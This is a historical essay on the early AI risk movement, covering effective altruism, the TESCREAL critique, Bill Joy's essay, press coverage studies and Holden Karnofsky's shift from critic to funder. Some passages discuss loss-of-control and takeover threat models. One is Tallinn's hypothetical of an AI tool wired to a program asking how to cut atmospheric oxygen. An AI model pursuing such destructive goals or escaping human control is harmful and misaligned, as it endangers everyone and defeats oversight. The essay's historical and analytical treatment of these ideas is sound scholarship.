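From about 2011, people concerned about AI gained allies who had come to the issue through effective altruism, a charitable movement that began largely at Oxford. There, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill were urging people to give more to the charities that did the most good per dollar, at first mainly those fighting global poverty. Ord also worked at FHI, so the two groups didn't have to find each other online.

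Effective altruists already reasoned in ways similar to Bostrom's. They thought that a life in a distant country counted as much as a life nearby, and many extended this to lives in the distant future. They compared causes by expected value and looked for neglected problems, where one more person or dollar would make the most difference. They were unusually willing to act on arguments with strange-sounding conclusions. Anyone who accepted all of this was close to Bostrom's position, even without wanting to live forever or upload a mind into a computer.

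GiveWell was slower to agree. Karnofsky took the danger of unfriendly AI seriously in 2011 but doubted that the Singularity Institute was the right group to deal with it. By September 2013, Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that grew out of GiveWell, had notes of a conversation with Shulman about existential risks and the people and organizations working on them (Open Philanthropy, 2013). A careful donor might now investigate the subject, whatever they thought of the Singularity Institute.

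In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres describe a change from one school of thought to another. They say the first wave of research was explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and the second grew out of longtermism, an ethical view closely associated with effective altruism that gives great weight to the long-term future.

The AI risk groups gained recruits and supporters, some of whom later funded the field. They also gained an argument they could use with people who disliked transhumanism. Effective altruists gained a cause that seemed, by their own methods, even more important than poverty, along with about ten years of writing on it. The cause also created a lasting disagreement among them, because many had joined wanting measurable results and nobody could measure progress toward preventing extinction. But the alliance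 came too late to explain how the early groups got through their first decade.

### Eugenics, utopia and apocalypse

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who co-wrote the history above, give the harshest account of these beliefs. In a 2024 article they grouped seven ideologies under the name TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *Whose Safety?*, they argue that these ideologies form a second wave of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They say this second wave inherits the first wave's ideas about IQ, and that most of its supporters dream of creating a mind more intelligent and rational than any human.

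There is a good deal of evidence that the ideologies are related. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came from the Extropians' list, and several of the other ideologies were those of the Singularity Institute, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might fail to reach its potential, because intellectually accomplished people in some places seemed to have fewer children. In January 2023 he apologized for an email he sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

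The critics also object that some people's suffering counts for too little. *Whose Safety?* argues that people who reason from total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being, do not treat harm to a particular group, such as Black people, as an existential problem. It quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that once humanity is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". In the worked example, if 10<sup>17</sup> future lives outweigh ridicule, they also outweigh almost any injustice to people alive today, unless the person doing the sum has another moral principle that limits such trade-offs.

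Defenders can answer some of this. Bostrom added that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, and that human evolution was too slow for dysgenic pressures to matter before other developments made them irrelevant. The origins of an argument also do not determine whether it is right, so Huxley's views on heredity have no bearing on how dangerous an AI system would be if it escaped human control.

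Another reply is that many of today's researchers do not hold these doctrines. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace AI safety's roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but report that the field has since broadened in response to criticism to include areas such as technical governance and system safety. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who had worked in the area for 4.4 years on average, so most had arrived long after 2014. The survey had no questions on transhumanism or longtermism, and it included many people from the ethics side, so we cannot use it to estimate how many researchers reject these doctrines. Better evidence comes from individuals such as Geoffrey Hinton, who became worried about AI after a long career in neural network research, without taking part in the Extropians' mailing list.

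This reply matters for judging the field now, but it changes little about the history of the years of low attention, when leading members of the early groups were openly transhumanist. Torres and SJ Beard, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, agree on that point. If Gebru and Torres are right about how strongly these ideas appealed to people, the case that beliefs kept the groups going is stronger. They also describe adherents who try to build superintelligence first because of the threat of apocalypse. That description fits Yudkowsky well in 2000, but less well after he changed his mind.

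Others have compared these beliefs to a religion. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan compared Yudkowsky to a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, because he considers both smart people with preposterous beliefs. There are real similarities to religion. The early singularitarians expected a single event to end death and suffering, they had an approximate date for it, and only a small group understood what was coming. One Extropian on the list praised an older version of the Extropian principles as easy "to chant". Yudkowsky (2000) replied by inviting her to read his own principles, and added that they needed revision.

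He had anticipated the comparison. In the *Principles* he insisted that the singularity was a natural event that people would cause with technology, and he asked anyone who interpreted it religiously to keep quiet about it. He also said that a good outcome was not guaranteed. The 2010 date depended on an early start and on funding, so when the year passed, nobody had to explain away a failed prophecy. Most importantly, he publicly abandoned the most comforting part of the doctrine, the belief that great intelligence would be kind.

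*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) offers some evidence from a later generation. Bliss, a law professor, interviewed 53 people in the legal wing of the movement against existential risk and studied one of its organizations from the inside. He found that its culture encouraged people to express uncertainty and to support those who disagreed, which would be surprising in a strict faith. But lawyers in the 2020s may have behaved quite differently from programmers in 2000, and a group can encourage argument about details while everyone accepts the main conclusion.

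### Believers who never worked on AI risk

These beliefs do not seem to have been enough to keep people working, since many transhumanists expected superintelligence and never did anything about its dangers. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) presented Extropianism as a philosophy of reason and progress, and some of its followers liked it because it was cheerful. One of them, in an online introduction called *Extropianism*, described it as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, and pointed out that wheat had become cheaper while the population grew. People who had joined to get away from predictions of disaster were unlikely to start working on a new one.

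The people who stayed believed that superintelligence would be dangerous unless somebody solved a hard problem first, and that a few people starting early might solve it. A more general belief in the singularity cannot explain who stayed. Goertzel and Kurzweil were also interested in superintelligence, but Goertzel tried to build one and Kurzweil mostly wrote and spoke about the benefits.

Even the narrower beliefs rarely led to a change of career. Most of the 200 or so people who picked unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe in LessWrong's 2013 survey were not working on the problem. Some donated, and others may have thought they had the wrong skills or that there was nothing useful to do. Yudkowsky had noticed this in 2000, when he wrote that activism for many singularitarians might simply mean waiting for something to do.

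The beliefs were probably necessary, since it is hard to see why anyone would have spent ten years on such an unrewarding subject without them. But the people who acted on them usually also had other support, such as a salary, a patron or friends who took the work seriously. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that existential risks were not yet hurting anyone, so people who worked to reduce them got less of a "feel-good dividend" than other philanthropists. He did not expect good arguments alone to make up for this, and suggested changing popular morality to give such people more credit and approval.

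## The objection that this was a new movement, not a dormant one

Salaries, patrons, friends and strong beliefs can keep any small group going, including one that has never been large. Abeyance applies only to movements that lose wide support and hold on until it returns. The National Woman's Party came out of the campaign for the vote with members, a leader and lobbying experience. If the Singularity Institute and FHI had no such predecessor, they were simply young organizations with an unpopular subject. But by 2000 people had been warning about intelligent machines for about fifty years, and one of those warnings made headlines three months before Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute.

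### Fifty years of warnings

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip humans, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas about AI as a danger. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue its assigned purpose faster than people could step in, so they had better be sure it was the purpose they wanted. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned from experience, published a rebuttal in the same journal that year.

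I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. He set out the idea in 1959 and called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. According to *History of AI Risk Thought*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he hoped in 1970 that people would discuss the matter thoroughly within ten years. They did not, and in 1982 he was still writing about how one might design ethics for a machine.

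Turing, Wiener and Good were eminent, but none of them started an organization to work on the problem or recruited people to it. They also did not have much of a research program. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Burden and colleagues (2023) call most thinking on the subject before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative".

Earlier writers did leave arguments, and the Singularity Institute took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser was the institute's director when he compiled the timeline. But published arguments can survive in libraries without anyone looking after them. A young feminist in 1966 could meet people who had worked with Alice Paul for decades, or Paul herself. The founders of the Singularity Institute had no older members to learn from, and they inherited no tactics beyond writing essays.

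### Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached many more people when *Wired* made his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* its cover story in April 2000. Joy (2000) dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually require only knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so a small group could cause enormous destruction, deliberately or by accident.

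Joy thought that defensive technologies would be at least as dangerous as the things they defended against. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He wanted inspections, a Hippocratic-style oath for scientists, and engineers willing to blow the whistle.

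Joy's essay drew a large response. *Wired*'s introduction to readers' letters about it reported headlines and a debate that had reached members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle, although the magazine had an interest in emphasizing the attention. That April, Stanford held a symposium with Joy, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. Brown and Duguid (2000) objected that Joy saw technology as a juggernaut and overlooked the ways society might control it. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) called it arrogant to think that human logic could predict the effects of such research.

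Few of the people who later worked on AI risk sided with Joy. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropians' website, accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technology. In June a member of the Extropians' email list reported, in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), that *Wired* had printed replies from 85 readers. The writer had expected them to rake Joy "over the coals as we have done here", and was disappointed that most were favorable. Yudkowsky also opposed suppressing technology, and that July he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build the kind of machine Joy feared. The institute can hardly have been keeping Joy's cause alive when its founders opposed it.

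Nobody else continued it either. At the end of the essay, Joy mentioned two discussions at events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and a proposal to extend the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003) is an interview with Joy from three and a half years after the essay, soon after he had left Sun. By then he had written two follow-up books and published neither. He thought people no longer needed the first, a wake-up call, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he was not satisfied with the remedies in the second. He had also published a short list of suggestions in *The Washington Post*, and wished it had received more attention.

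Joy had fame, a sympathetic audience and a definite policy, but by the end of 2003 he still had no organization to pursue it. If his essay was a first peak of public concern, that peak lasted only months and left no abeyance structure. The contrast with the Singularity Institute, which almost nobody had heard of, suggests that a few committed people help a cause more than a burst of publicity does.

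### Measuring the attention

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured how the press covered AI over thirty years. They extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph and rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was. They also marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

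Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in the whole period, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles a year. Some were probably errors, because the researchers accepted a label if just one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong, but a stricter rule would have missed two-fifths of the real cases.

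Coverage of AI as a whole fell after 1987, when companies and funders lost faith in the field, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, two to three times as many articles were optimistic as pessimistic, but the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015, which makes it less likely that they were only measuring the tastes of one newspaper's editors.

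Full texts were not available for the years before 1986, so they searched short summaries of articles back to 1956. Only 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977, so none of the newspaper's summaries mentioned "artificial intelligence" when Wiener and Good published their warnings. The search would have missed an article about "thinking machines", but the summaries that mentioned robots were mostly about missiles and, later, spacecraft.

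The newspaper's coverage shows no earlier wave of concern about losing control of AI. The AI boom of the 1980s was in products and expectations, and the worry that peaked at its end, in 1988, was that the field was making too little progress. The low-attention years also fall into two periods. Until 2009, the press barely covered the subject. After that, fears about AI were a small but growing part of a fast-growing topic, and the institutes had an easier time than the label "low-attention" suggests.

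Later evidence is harder to compare. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and a more negative tone, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. That study measured anxiety in general rather than fear of losing control. Google's public search data start in 2004, too late to cover Joy's essay, and show relative interest rather than numbers of searches. By 2025 and 2026, though, pollsters were regularly asking the public about AI risk, and nobody would have paid for such polls in 2005.

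### When leading AI researchers considered the danger

The rise in coverage began a few months after a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the members, all well-known researchers, to consider the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. They split into three groups, on long-term dangers, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

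In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group on long-term dangers recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman also noted that the biologists who met in 1975 did so during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, whereas AI researchers tended to find their field's progress disappointing.

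The panel didn't dismiss the subject completely. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. At least one member, David McAllester, disagreed with the majority. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that he told its writer the singularity would definitely happen eventually and might come within a couple of decades.

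The New York Times covered the panel under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), although most of the panel had rejected that fear. The panel was partly intended to reassure people, and the AI risk groups had no part in organizing it, but it put the subject on a front page. Fast and Horvitz note that the story and the revival of neural networks both preceded the rise in coverage, but say the cause is unclear.

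About five years later, in his talk slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". He said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) described a Stanford program that grew out of the panel and would report every five years for a century. Loss of control was one of its 18 suggested topics. Horvitz wrote that such anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", but this did not amount to joining the people who had them.

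### A theory of intellectual movements

Abeyance theory is little help in understanding skeptical experts, because the National Woman's Party was not trying to change an academic field. Frickel and Gross (2005) addressed such resistance directly in a rival theory. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, they argued that new fields and schools of thought spread in much the same way as social movements. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as an organized, collective effort to pursue a program of research or thought that others in the field resist. They considered these movements political because success would redistribute attention, jobs and prestige. The movements also last for a limited time.

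Frickel and Gross proposed four conditions that help such a movement:

- High-status intellectuals are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day.
- The movement can get funding, jobs and prestige.
- Its members have places where they can spend time with potential recruits.
- They present their ideas in ways that appeal to the concerns of people in the field.

Muehlhauser (2014), then MIRI's director, summarized this theory for MIRI's readers in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* and asked Frickel who might put it to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. He said that many scientists believe the best new ideas win, but he thought the winning ideas were those whose champions had organized support for them. Muehlhauser's interest is a small piece of evidence that in July 2014 MIRI saw itself as part of a new movement that might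 succeed, rather than as what was left of one that had failed.

Nobody designed either theory for the AI risk groups, but each implies something about how they should have developed.

| | Abeyance theory | Frickel and Gross's theory | The AI risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A larger movement that has lost most of its supporters | Respected intellectuals who are unhappy with their field | Mostly a transhumanist email list |
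| Size during the quiet years | Shrinks to a loyal core | Grows with money and recruits | Grew from three founders to two institutes and a busy forum |
| High-status academics | Matter less than loyal members | Matter from the start | Few before 2009, when a panel of them was mostly skeptical |
| Narrow membership | Helps the group last | Costs it recruits and allies | Selective about staff, but open to the public at conferences and online |

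Frickel and Gross explain the growth better. The Singularity Institute expanded after 2005, when it found large donors, and LessWrong gave it a place to meet recruits. Their condition about how a movement presents its ideas also fits. Talk of a singularity put AI researchers off, but the panel that rejected the singularity wanted more work on verifying how complex systems behave, so people could raise the safety problem in those terms. In his slides, Selman recommended safeguards with provable limits on a system's behavior under the heading "Friendly AI by design", and credited Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky had been using the name "Friendly AI" since at least 2001, but Russell had more standing among AI researchers because he had co-written the field's textbook.

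Frickel and Gross's condition about high-status intellectuals explains much less well how the movement began. Turing, Wiener, Good and Joy all had high status, but no lasting movement formed around them, while one did form around Yudkowsky, who had not finished high school. Frickel and Gross wrote only that a movement is "more likely" to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints, so one exception does not refute them. But it suggests that status matters most once somebody has organized a group and written down its arguments, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had by the time Russell gave his keynote at Oxford in 2013.

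Endorsements from prominent figures such as Russell and Bostrom were slow to establish AI safety as a field. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) still called it a "nascent research community." It had regular workshops at the big AI conferences but no independent conference.

The theory also fits poorly with where the early groups worked. Frickel and Gross mostly had in mind people trying to change a field from within, but the Singularity Institute was entirely outside universities. Frickel described several extensions of the theory to Muehlhauser, and one by the sociologist Mikaila Arthur is probably a closer match because it covers how outside social movements change academic fields.

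Still, Frickel and Gross started from better evidence than Taylor did because, unlike her, they used failures as well as successes. Frickel admitted to Muehlhauser that we can learn little from case studies about the wider conditions that produce these movements, and called the theory a product "still under development".

### What remains of the comparison

A defender of abeyance theory can concede that concern about AI risk had no earlier peak and argue that the theory still applies. The people at the Singularity Institute had to keep going for years with little outside reward, as the feminists of the 1940s did. Close ties, secure positions for a few central people and a good explanation of why everyone else was wrong should help both groups, because a group needs these things when it lacks support, whether it lost that support or never had it.

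This reply is reasonable, and it saves part of the comparison. It covers two of the functions Taylor attributed to an abeyance structure, keeping a network together and giving its members a shared identity, as well as the trait she called culture. It does not cover preserving goals and tactics, since the groups had inherited hardly any and kept changing their own. It also does not cover exclusiveness in Taylor's sense, because a group that has never had a mass membership cannot narrow to a vanguard.

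The people involved were also in different situations. The last active members of the National Woman's Party had to live with the decline of something they had helped to build, while a programmer who found LessWrong in 2010 had suffered no such defeat. An empty meeting was a sign of failure to the feminists, whereas the shortage of other people was one of the main arguments for the programmer to join. Loyalty probably explains more of the feminists' persistence, and recruitment more of the AI risk groups'.

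Neural network research is a much better example of abeyance within AI. Researchers developed the core ideas behind today's networks by the mid-1980s, and interest was high for a while, but Selman recalled that many of them then moved on to other methods. A small group that included Geoffrey Hinton carried on, and when computers became powerful enough and data plentiful enough, its members had the techniques and the students to take advantage. The field had an early peak, a long decline, a loyal core and a revival, which is the full sequence Taylor described.

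If the theory no longer requires an earlier peak, it applies to almost any small group that lasts, including most new religions and many chess clubs. It is more accurate to say the AI risk groups relied on some of the same mechanisms as a movement in abeyance. Taylor's larger claim was that a surviving core helps a movement revive. That claim can't be tested on AI risk before 2014, because the cause had not yet been popular enough to have a revival.

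## Whether the early groups caused the growth after 2014

In the ten years after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, AI risk went from the concern of a few dozen people to a field with university centers, company research teams and hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. The early groups were there when the field grew, just as members of the National Woman's Party were there when activists founded NOW. But AI itself was improving quickly in those years, and many people might have started to worry about it without help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

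### What carried over

The early groups' clearest contribution is *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote over about five years at FHI, an institute that existed to give him time for such work. The book got a stronger reception than anything the early groups had written before. Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who had just taken over the startup investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

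A few people building AI were taking the subject seriously by January 2011, three years before the book came out. Demis Hassabis spoke that month at the conference where FHI circulated the early manuscript. He had already founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and he and Legg had spoken at the Singularity Summit the summer before. Nobody has reported that the draft changed his plans. In the exchange that GiveWell published, Tallinn recalled that another speaker, Moshe Looks of Google, told AI developers in the audience to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

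The Singularity Institute probably helped DeepMind get its early money from Thiel. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Hassabis approached Thiel at a party at Thiel's home with a remark about chess that he had spent a year preparing. Thiel met DeepMind's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, the two men instead met at Yudkowsky's annual Summit. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them. The accounts are compatible if the party took place around the time of the 2010 Summit.

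Tallinn did the most to turn the early groups' concern into larger institutions. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers and people from the early groups together in Puerto Rico, and afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave FLI $10 million for that research, which Ough calls the first major funding for work on AI safety. After an open competition, FLI awarded about $7 million that summer to 37 projects, mostly at universities.

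Jan Leike's career is weaker evidence. After a period at FHI, he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers later used it to train ChatGPT and most of its rivals. But Leike arrived at FHI in 2016, so he was part of the later growth, and he already had a doctorate on reinforcement learning, so he might well have done similar work elsewhere. Still, FHI's survival gave him a place to work on safety when few existed.

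| Link to the later field | Main reason for doubt | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom writes *Superintelligence* at FHI | Someone else might have written a similar book | Strong |
| Tallinn helps found the Cambridge center and FLI | His co-founders might have gone ahead without him | Strong |
| Thiel invests in DeepMind | Accounts of the introduction differ, and other investors might have paid | Moderate |
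| Leike works at FHI | He came after 2014, already trained | Weak to moderate |
| Hassabis speaks at FHI's 2011 conference | He already had a company and knew the arguments | Weak |

### How Karnofsky went from critic to funder

The evidence about Holden Karnofsky is better because he published his opinions as they changed. He first heard about AI risk from people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he still didn't think donors should support the Singularity Institute.

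In the comments, Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, compared giving to such a cause with voting. A vote in an American swing state might have a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people call voting irrational. A one in ten million chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 1 percent would lower the risk by one in a billion, and Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he objected that nobody had any basis for it. Beckstead later worked at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky.

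Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn began with a phone call on May 10, 2011. Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn put the chance of an AI disaster killing everyone "in double digits" and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI was probably too vague to apply to whatever people eventually built. He said there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off.

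The two men continued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky imagined an extremely capable AI that worked like Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. The AI would calculate the consequences of an action and print them, and people would decide what to do. Tallinn answered that someone could easily attach a simple program that acted on the answers, such as one that kept asking which messages to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected AI developers to use an early system as a programmer, because they were always short of programmers. By the end he thought there was less than a 10 percent chance, and probably less than 1 percent, that the first such AI would be a harmless adviser and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous one. Karnofsky thought most of their disagreement was about philosophy and human behavior, and little of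 it was about computer science.

A year later Karnofsky set out his case against the institute on LessWrong. Karnofsky (2012) made three main objections to its argument:

- A "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
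- The institute had ignored the difference between a tool, which works out the best action and displays it, and an agent, which carries it out. He thought tools were safer and that nearly all existing software worked that way.
- The institute's scenario required a sudden jump to an AI far more capable than people. He expected more limited programs to change the world first, which would make theories from 2012 irrelevant.

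Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the danger. He repeated his concerns from 2011 about the staff's record and lack of expert support, and added that they seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without good evidence. Thiel and Kurzweil supported the institute, but as far as he could tell, neither agreed with its views on Friendly AI. He suggested that donors who worried about human extinction put their money into a fund and wait for a better organization. So he already accepted the cause as at least promising three years before he funded any work on it.

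Muehlhauser, who read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, agreed that its complaints were either right or ones the institute had not clearly answered. In the replies, he recalled that he phoned the institute's advisors when he became director, and most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not been able to run the organization himself. He also replied that calling the system a tool would not make the mathematics, which was the difficult part, much easier.

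Karnofsky kept talking to people on both sides. GiveWell (2012) took notes on a conversation in December 2012 with a group that included Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who later became a prominent safety researcher. In October 2013, Karnofsky called a meeting with Amodei, Steinhardt, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013) records that he opened it by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. In a conversation in January 2014, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were still asking Karnofsky what he thought about existential risk (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

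By then he had begun to change his mind, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if they ignored MIRI they must have good reasons. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, describes how that assumption failed after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the danger or were afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular argument against it. He started a formal investigation in January 2014, and by June he suspected that the subject's neglect was a mistake.

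Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he read weak. None of the AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico meeting convinced him that there was no strong hidden counterargument, though he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. Progress in AI also weakened his own argument, because deep learning systems were hard to inspect and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

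By early 2015 he thought the danger was real, but he wondered whether Musk's gift and the publicity meant the field no longer needed him. Open Philanthropy looked closely at FLI's competition and added about $1.2 million to it. It then hired Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first AI safety researchers, to survey the field. Larger grants followed, including about $5.5 million in 2016 for a new center under Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and $30 million in 2017 for OpenAI.

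The early groups introduced Karnofsky to the problem and gave him eight years of arguments about it, but they couldn't persuade him on their own. He needed to see how people with more standing reacted, and those people were reacting to a book that had come out of FHI. When he looked for the real experts, he found nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

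### The case that it would have happened anyway

In 2012 a neural network by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won the leading image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and in 2016 a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Researchers who saw this rapid progress could have begun to wonder where it would lead even if they had never read a transhumanist mailing list.

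Russell could probably have started a field by himself. He and Norvig had already asked what would happen if AI research succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, in 1995. He knew the important people, and he could give students a safety problem without damaging their careers. In April 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, he published an article on the danger with Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. Hawking's name alone would have put it in the newspapers. These advantages and Musk's money look like enough to have produced a research field without the Singularity Institute or FHI.

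But these people and events had ties to the early groups. The physicists' article said that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem outside four small nonprofit institutes. Two were MIRI and FHI, and Tallinn had helped found the other two. Musk recommended Bostrom's book to his followers in August 2014, five months before he gave FLI the money. Russell's textbook had cited Yudkowsky in 2009, and he had given the keynote at FHI's conference in 2013.

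These ties do not prove that the early groups were necessary. A small network of determined people will try to meet every famous person who shows an interest, so its members will appear in the field's history whether or not they caused anything. The best evidence that they were not necessary may be that Hinton, who had heard these arguments for years, became publicly alarmed only in 2023, after he saw what language models could do. Progress in AI was enough to persuade him, but only eight years after the Puerto Rico conference.

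### The comparison with AI ethics

Research on fairness and ethics in AI grew over the same period. It deals mostly with present harms, such as software that treats people differently because of their race. A regular workshop on fairness in machine learning began in 2014, and by 2018 the subject had its own conference. The field grew without an equivalent of the Singularity Institute or a group that sustained it on a mailing list for fourteen years.

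AI safety and AI ethics are now about the same size as research fields, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 covered both. About 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, so neither field grew by borrowing the other's researchers.

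If AI ethics reached the same size without a small core of early believers, perhaps AI safety could have too. But the count covers only the years after both fields were well established, so it can't be used to tell how either began. It also leaves out work published only online, which includes a good deal of safety research. And Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly enough to include making systems robust to unusual data, which engineers would have studied even if nobody had worried about extinction.

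AI ethics also had advantages that AI risk lacked. It could draw on law, sociology and the study of science and technology, which already had professors, journals and students. It could also point to people who had been harmed. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that a program American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Editors and university departments could immediately see why that mattered. A superintelligence had not yet harmed anyone, and no established discipline was responsible for studying the risk. Karnofsky also concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. The comparison suggests that a long-lived core matters most for problems that are not yet hurting anyone.

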